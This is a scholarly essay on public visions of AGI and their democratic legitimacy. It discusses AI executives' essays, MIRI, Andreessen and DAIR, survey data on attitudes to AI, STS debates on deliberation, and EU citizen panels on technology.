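Nieborg and colleagues do not use the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, and their short paper neither lists the 44 texts nor explains how they coded them. The mix of sources affects what the texts can show about OpenAI's public vision, because a journalist's profile of Altman gives the journalist's view of the company, and people do not write private emails to persuade the public. The researchers call OpenAI's ideas a "grab bag", and some of the ideas contradict one another. This suggests that OpenAI makes different arguments to different audiences,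 which falls short of a shared vision of the good society.

### Three camps outside the companies

Many influential visions of AGI come from people who do not run AI companies. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compare three camps on four dimensions, using one text to represent each camp. *The Problem* (2025), by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents those who fear human extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists, who want faster development and less regulation. The research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022 represents critical scholars, who focus on present harms such as surveillance and labor exploitation.

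| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity unless governments halt or strictly regulate its development | Growth and technology bring abundance | Technology serves marginalized communities, who can refuse harmful systems |
| Social order and values | Safety and survival | Free markets and merit, with entrepreneurs leading progress | Solidarity, shared power and pay for people who take part in research |
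| Role of science and technology | Capable of great progress or destruction | The solution to every material problem | Political, and answerable to community needs |
| Determinism and human agency | Catastrophe, unless countries act together quickly | Progress, unless governments obstruct it | Deeper inequality, unless communities resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps are deterministic, because each considers the future settled unless people adopt its own remedy. This stretches the meaning of "deterministic", since a warning that something will happen unless people act is usually meant to make them act, and DAIR explicitly says that people can decide not to build a technology. The comparison better supports the narrower point that each camp leaves little room for remedies other than its own.

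Because the study uses only one text per camp, it also cannot show how much people within a camp disagree. MIRI mostly describes a future it wants to prevent, so its vision does not fit well with a definition that covers only desirable futures.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev also see deterministic thinking in government policy, for example in a 2023 US executive order that used computing power as a trigger for regulation. They acknowledge not knowing how such ideas reach policymakers. MIRI's text came after the order, so it can at most represent ideas that were already circulating.

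Andreessen is at least as optimistic as Altman, but he dismisses people who urge caution, whereas Altman and Amodei concede that there are risks. This difference may arise because the head of an AI company has to reassure regulators and customers in a way that an investor does not, which would support Barkett's theory. It could equally be due to temperament.

### Does the public share these visions?

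Barkett concedes that the essays are only "attempts at imaginary projection" and that showing stabilization would require evidence of how people received them. Yet Barkett also calls the two companies the "primary architects" of the imaginary through which the public understands AGI, which is a claim about reception. The visions certainly reached an audience, since Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, reported on Altman's essay for *Fortune* the day after it appeared. But news coverage shows only that a vision was public, and readers may have rejected it.

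Surveys come closer to measuring whether people share a vision. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed provisional data from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. The data cover 40,960 people in 24 country samples, which do not include China or India. Of the 33,803 people who said AI was either good or bad for humanity, 57.4 percent said good. That is about 47 percent of the whole sample, because roughly 12 percent had never heard of AI and others did not know or did not answer.

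These answers rule out a consensus across the samples that AI is good for humanity, or that it is bad. They are much weaker evidence of what people think of Altman's and Amodei's visions. One person might call AI good for humanity because it helps doctors, without having any view on superintelligence. Another might agree with Altman that superintelligence is coming soon, and call AI bad for that reason. The question did not cover who should build AI or whether anyone can stop it, and Flanders and Nungsari acknowledge that a single broad question "cannot recover a complete sociotechnical imaginary".

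The best predictor of a favorable answer was the belief that science and technology make the world better. AI executives may therefore be appealing to a faith in progress that many people already had. The survey can't show that the essays changed anyone's mind, because each person answered it only once, and fieldwork for 16 of the samples began in 2024, the year the essays appeared.

The results complicate Barkett's claim that people outside the technical community, particularly in the global South, emphasize precaution more than the essays do. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the countries into three groups by their values. Among people who gave a judgment, 65.7 percent viewed AI favorably in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the highest share of the three groups. The share was 61.0 percent in a group that includes the United States, Japan and Sweden, and 57.3 percent in one that includes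 Bolivia, Kenya and Pakistan. The 65.7 percent figure leaves out many people, especially in Egypt and Indonesia, who gave no judgment. People who view AI favorably can also be cautious about it, and earlier surveys found that people often want stronger oversight even when they see AI's benefits.

The popularity of chatbots is not good evidence of a shared vision either. Koenig, whose work Flanders and Nungsari draw on, distinguishes between people's willingness to use AI themselves, their willingness to let it make decisions, and their views on whether society should adopt it. Someone can use ChatGPT every day without wanting the world Altman describes. To find out how many people want it, researchers would have to ask separately whether they expect AGI, whether they would like to live in the society these executives describe, and whether they think companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic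 should lead the effort to create it.

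## Whether the concept can show that a vision lacks democratic legitimacy

Some scholars who study visions of AI also object to them on democratic grounds. Democratic legitimacy is the rightful authority of a decision or institution, judged by a democratic standard such as consent, accountability or a say for the people affected. An objection of this kind usually combines three claims:

- The vision gives someone, such as a government or a company, authority over the future.
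- The people who would live in that future had no say in it.
- The authority is therefore illegitimate.

The concept of an imaginary helps most with the claim about authority. Because Jasanoff's definition includes social order, researchers who use it look for who leads in a vision, who benefits and who has to adapt. Close reading can show, for example, that an essay gives AI companies the leading role, but not who took part in the decisions behind a vision. To find that out, researchers need to know who attended the meetings, who saw the drafts and who could change or block the result.

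Even clear evidence that people were excluded doesn't settle whether the authority is illegitimate, because that also depends on the standard of legitimacy applied. Citizens have no vote on a central bank's interest rates, for example, but many people accept the bank's authority because an elected parliament set its mandate and can change it. Someone who thinks that affected people must take part in every major decision would disagree, even while accepting the same facts.

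### Companies without a state's accountability

Barkett stops short of calling AI companies illegitimate, and even writes that they did not claim their position illegitimately. The "normative concern" is that they do the same imaginative work as states without the same accountability. The argument can be written out as follows:

1. By describing the future in public, AI companies help to settle who has authority over technology, as states do.
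2. States answer to the public for this work through formal institutions, and AI companies do not.
3. Anyone who does this work should answer to the public for it.
4. Therefore, outsiders should be able to contest the companies' authority.

Barkett argues for the first two premises but doesn't state the third. The conclusion depends on the third, because the first two only describe a difference between states and companies.

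The unstated premise is too broad. Churches, novelists and campaigners also promote visions of the future, and in a democracy they don't need the public's permission. Barkett could limit the premise to organizations that both build a technology and describe its future, as the essay stresses AI companies now do. The narrower premise is more convincing, because a company that releases a powerful system can impose risks on people who never agreed to them. But the objection would then be mainly to the companies' power to build AI, and it would apply even if Altman and Amodei had never published their visions. Those visions would add to the problem if they helped the companies avoid regulation, but researchers would have to show that they did.

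The contrast with states is also weaker than Barkett suggests. Barkett uses South Korea's nuclear program as an example of a vision from an institution with "formal accountability and democratic legitimacy". But one of Jasanoff and Kim's main sources for that vision is the 1972 constitution, which President Park Chung-hee introduced under martial law.

Barkett says that both essays present people who suffer from disease, poverty and authoritarian rule as the main beneficiaries of AGI, although these people had no part in deciding what AGI should be or which risks are acceptable. They didn't help write the essays, and they plausibly had no influence on the companies' decisions either, but the essays are not evidence of how the companies decide.

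### Which humans does "human-centric" AI serve?

Oleart and Flores Moleón are blunter. They call the European Union's promise of "human-centric" AI "political bullshit", meaning language that deceives the public and avoids unavoidable trade-offs. They ask whether the humans at the center are billionaires such as Mark Zuckerberg or the exploited workers in the Global South who label data and moderate content. Their argument runs roughly like this:

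1. The EU promises human-centric AI without specifying whose interests come first when interests conflict.
2. The promise makes AI seem good for everyone and hides the conflict between technology companies and the rest of society.
3. EU institutions treat these companies as neutral experts and partners, despite their conflict of interest.
4. As a result, political choices look technical, and the public has less room to influence them.
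5. Choices that affect everyone should be open to political contest, without a privileged place for companies that profit from the outcome.
6. Therefore, the EU's approach is undemocratic.

The verdict depends on the fifth premise, which many people would accept, but the factual premises are more open to dispute. A vague phrase can result from a compromise between many governments and parties, so its vagueness doesn't prove an intent to deceive. To show that the public lost influence, researchers would need to find out which options citizens' groups and legislators proposed and who removed them. The elected European Parliament and the member states' governments also approved the AI Act. A critic can reply that heavy lobbying influenced what they approved, but this reply relies on a stricter standard, which requires not only elected representatives but also comparable influence for citizens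 and companies.

Oleart and Flores Moleón also judge the EU's approach on its substance as well as its procedure. They find it "normatively problematic by itself" because it does not question surveillance capitalism, Shoshana Zuboff's term for a business model that turns human experience into behavioral data, and they call for "democratic and decolonial counterweights" to the large technology companies. If citizens voted to keep this business model after a long and fair debate, the result would be democratic by most procedural standards, and Oleart and Flores Moleón would presumably still oppose it. They may be right to, but their objection would then concern justice more than democratic legitimacy.

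### The democracy paradox

STS scholars often recommend public deliberation when experts or companies have too much authority. In *A democracy paradox in studies of science and technology* (2011), Eva Lövbrand, Roger Pielke and Silke Beck ask what justifies this recommendation. They examine a 2007 report for the European Commission, *Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously*, which applied ideas from STS to the governance of science.

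The report takes its account of legitimacy from deliberative democracy, the theory that political decisions become legitimate through free discussion among the people they may affect. *Diversifying the Deliberative Turn* (Scott, 2021) summarizes the strict conditions that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas set for such discussion. Everyone affected must be able to join. Participants must rely on argument instead of threats, be willing to change their minds, and give reasons that all could reasonably accept and that aim at the common good.

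These conditions are hard to reconcile with STS, whose scholars have argued for decades that knowledge always comes from a particular place and that claims to universal reason deserve suspicion. The 2007 report celebrates diversity and dissent, while Habermas expected good deliberation to end in consensus. Scott reports that Lövbrand and colleagues see a "fundamental dividing line" here. If scholars use the theory to call deliberation legitimate but reject the conditions that make it so, they have no clear reason to prefer a citizens' panel to a committee of experts.

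In a blog post with the same title, Pielke (2011) adds that scholars' calls for deliberation almost always rest on the scholars' own authority, although their theory implies that such calls should rest on deliberation. But no first call for deliberation could meet that standard, because people can't deliberate about whether to deliberate until someone suggests it, just as the rules for a country's first election can't come from an election.

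The inconsistency over conditions is more serious, but scholars can resolve it. A scholar can deny that scientists have a neutral view and still believe, on moral grounds, that people deserve a say in what affects them, but must then state and defend that belief. Barkett calls for "broader deliberation" about AGI but leaves its procedures to future work with democratic theorists, so readers can't tell which conditions would make the deliberation legitimate.

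### Choosing a standard openly

Lövbrand, Pielke and Beck conclude that STS scholars will make a convincing case only if they specify consistent criteria of legitimacy and keep to them. Scholars could do this by accepting deliberative theory and testing every forum against its conditions. Scott warns that a process aimed at consensus tends to narrow the agenda and leave out difficult participants, and then to present the result as inclusive. Later deliberative theorists have made more room for disagreement.

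Scholars could also defend deliberation by its results. Lövbrand and colleagues consider this possibility but question whether STS has enough evidence for it. Some evidence comes from Britain, where the government-funded body Sciencewise has supported more than 30 public dialogues since 2004. In *STS and democracy co-produced?*, Pallett and Chilvers link these dialogues to several policy decisions, including one to allow, in limited circumstances, "three-parent" children conceived with another woman's mitochondrial DNA. This shows that dialogue can influence policy, but scholars would also need to show that the decisions were better or that the public accepted them more readily.

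Another option is to adopt a different theory of democracy. Pielke thinks this is necessary, and Scott suggests agonistic pluralism, which treats conflict between political adversaries as a normal part of democracy. This theory would suit Oleart and Flores Moleón fairly well, since they complain that the EU hides a conflict.

Brown (2015), in *Politicizing science*, doubts that scholars need a single correct conception of politics at all. Brown treats such conceptions as tools and judges them by how well they serve a purpose. He finds five in STS, and each would prompt a different question about an AI company's vision:

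| Conception | Purpose in STS | Question about an AI company's vision |
|---|---|---|
| Science is essentially political | Criticizing the idea that science is free of values | What values does the vision contain? |
| Science is politics by other means, because scientists build strategic alliances | Describing scientific practice | Which investors, researchers and officials has the company won over? |
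| Science is political when the people involved see it that way | Describing how people separate science from politics | Which choices do executives and regulators call technical? |
| Politics is the building of a common world out of people and things | Promoting a democracy that takes material things into account | What ways of life do the company's products make easier or harder? |
| Politics is purposeful activity aimed at collectively binding decisions, amid power and conflict | Promoting self-government through representative institutions | Who can turn the vision into a binding decision, and who can stop them? |

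Brown prefers the last conception for studying how science becomes a political issue in a democracy. He also distinguishes having political effects from being politics: "Not everything political is politics." An essay about AGI can have political effects without binding anyone. A scholar who has shown only that the essay has such effects has not yet identified a decision whose legitimacy is in doubt.

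Brown's approach softens the paradox, because scholars can use a standard for a purpose without claiming it is universally valid. The approach is less helpful to a scholar who accuses a company or government of acting illegitimately, since the accused may not share the scholar's purpose and can ask why the standard applies to them. Brown suggests that democratic legitimacy depends on public acceptance as well as good arguments, and scholars can supply only the arguments.

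### Can people impose a vision that everyone shares?

A further difficulty is that an imaginary is, by definition, collectively held. If the people affected by a vision share it, a critic can't easily claim that someone imposed it on them. The claim is more plausible if they don't share it, but then the vision may be only a vanguard vision, not an imaginary. Critics who call a company's vision an imaginary to stress its power therefore weaken their own case that the public had no part in it.

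The difficulty is smaller when one group holds the vision and another is harmed by it. Cecil Rhodes's vision for South Africa became collective, for example, but most of the people who lived under it had no say in it. Critics of AI visions can make a similar case if they identify who shares a vision and who is harmed by it.

People may also share a vision because they have never encountered an alternative. Barkett argues that futures in which AGI develops more slowly, or under different institutions, "simply do not appear" in the two essays. But readers can find such futures elsewhere, including in the writings of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and DAIR. To show that a lack of alternatives explains people's support, researchers would have to present people with alternatives and see whether they change their minds. Otherwise a critic could treat any agreement with a company as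 a sign of manipulation.

Critics have imaginaries too. Pallett and Chilvers find a "deliberative participatory democratic imaginary" both in British public dialogue and in much of the STS research of the time. The STS scholar Brian Wynne was a key expert witness for a 2000 House of Lords report in favor of making dialogue with the public a normal part of science policy. STS scholars later sat on the Sciencewise steering group. Guidelines, training and government contracts then made one model of dialogue standard, and some practitioners complained that large research companies had crowded out other approaches.

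The history of Sciencewise doesn't discredit public dialogue, but it means a critic can't condemn a company's vision merely for being an imaginary or for leaving out alternatives. The critic has to point to a relevant difference, for example that citizens could vote to end a dialogue program but have no comparable control over a company's plans.

### Forums for contesting a vision

In 2003 Jasanoff proposed "technologies of humility", which Barkett describes as institutional practices that expose the assumptions behind a technology and let people challenge them before they become fixed. Jasanoff suggested that such practices examine how experts frame a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how society can learn from experience. People can discuss these matters without agreeing on a complete theory of democracy, so the proposal is a practical reply to the paradox. The proposal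 still assumes that those affected deserve a hearing, a modest standard that many theories share.

Barkett doubts that general appeals for humility will work on AI executives, who already express humility before making large predictions. Barkett instead proposes forums that identify the points at which AI development could take another direction and treat those points as choices. In some forums, companies would also have to appear as commercial actors whose interests others could contest on equal terms. The people the essays name as beneficiaries would help define the future.

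Barkett does not think existing participatory methods can simply be carried over to AGI. Citizens have used them to discuss genomics, nuclear waste and infrastructure, where Barkett considers the trade-offs easier to specify. With AGI, even the developers don't know exactly what they are building.

This is a good reason to repeat such discussions as the technology changes, but the contrast is overstated. Nuclear waste involves uncertainty over thousands of years, yet people can still discuss how much risk to accept and who should bear it. They could do the same for AGI, and also discuss who should have the power to halt development if a system turns out to be dangerous.

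### Citizen panels in the European Union

A forum can also treat the future as settled. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) studied two citizen panels on technology. They attended every session, interviewed organizers, and analyzed the recommendations and the choice of experts. "Citizenwashing" means creating the illusion that citizens influence a decision while disregarding their input.

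In 2023 the European Commission brought together 150 EU citizens for three weekends to discuss virtual worlds. It asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", but not whether to develop them at all. Commission staff were the largest group of experts, followed by academics, then corporate representatives and IT consultants. The organizers showed a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without critical comment. On one day an improvisational theater troupe gave comic answers alongside the experts' real ones, and at the last working session a participant was still asking what the metaverse was. Of the 23 final recommendations, only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

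The Belgian government held a panel of 60 citizens on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Petit and Oleart again found that the organizers assumed the technology would advance, stressed that Europe was "lagging behind", and relied on experts who were mostly positive about AI. The EU institutions had already agreed on the AI Act, so the panel could influence only later policy.

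This study provides evidence about participation that close readings of essays and laws do not. It is more persuasive about the virtual worlds panel than about the Belgian case, because the panel's question ruled out rejecting the technology. The Belgian organizers asked for citizens' views on "the further evolution and development" of AI, and a participant could have answered that development should stop.

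Petit and Oleart also infer too much from the match between the recommendations and existing EU policy. They acknowledge that agreement with policy is not a problem in itself, but without a comparison group they cannot show what the citizens would have recommended after a different briefing. Organizers could test how much the briefing matters by giving similar panels different questions and experts.

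Petit and Oleart take a deeper objection to citizen panels from the political theorist Cristina Lafont, one that better briefings would not answer. She argues that small panels of randomly chosen citizens require everyone else to defer to them blindly, and that "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." By her standard, even a balanced panel with the power to reject a technology would not make the decision legitimate. Petit and Oleart therefore want panels connected to wider public debate and to the parties, unions and civil society groups that already take part in it.
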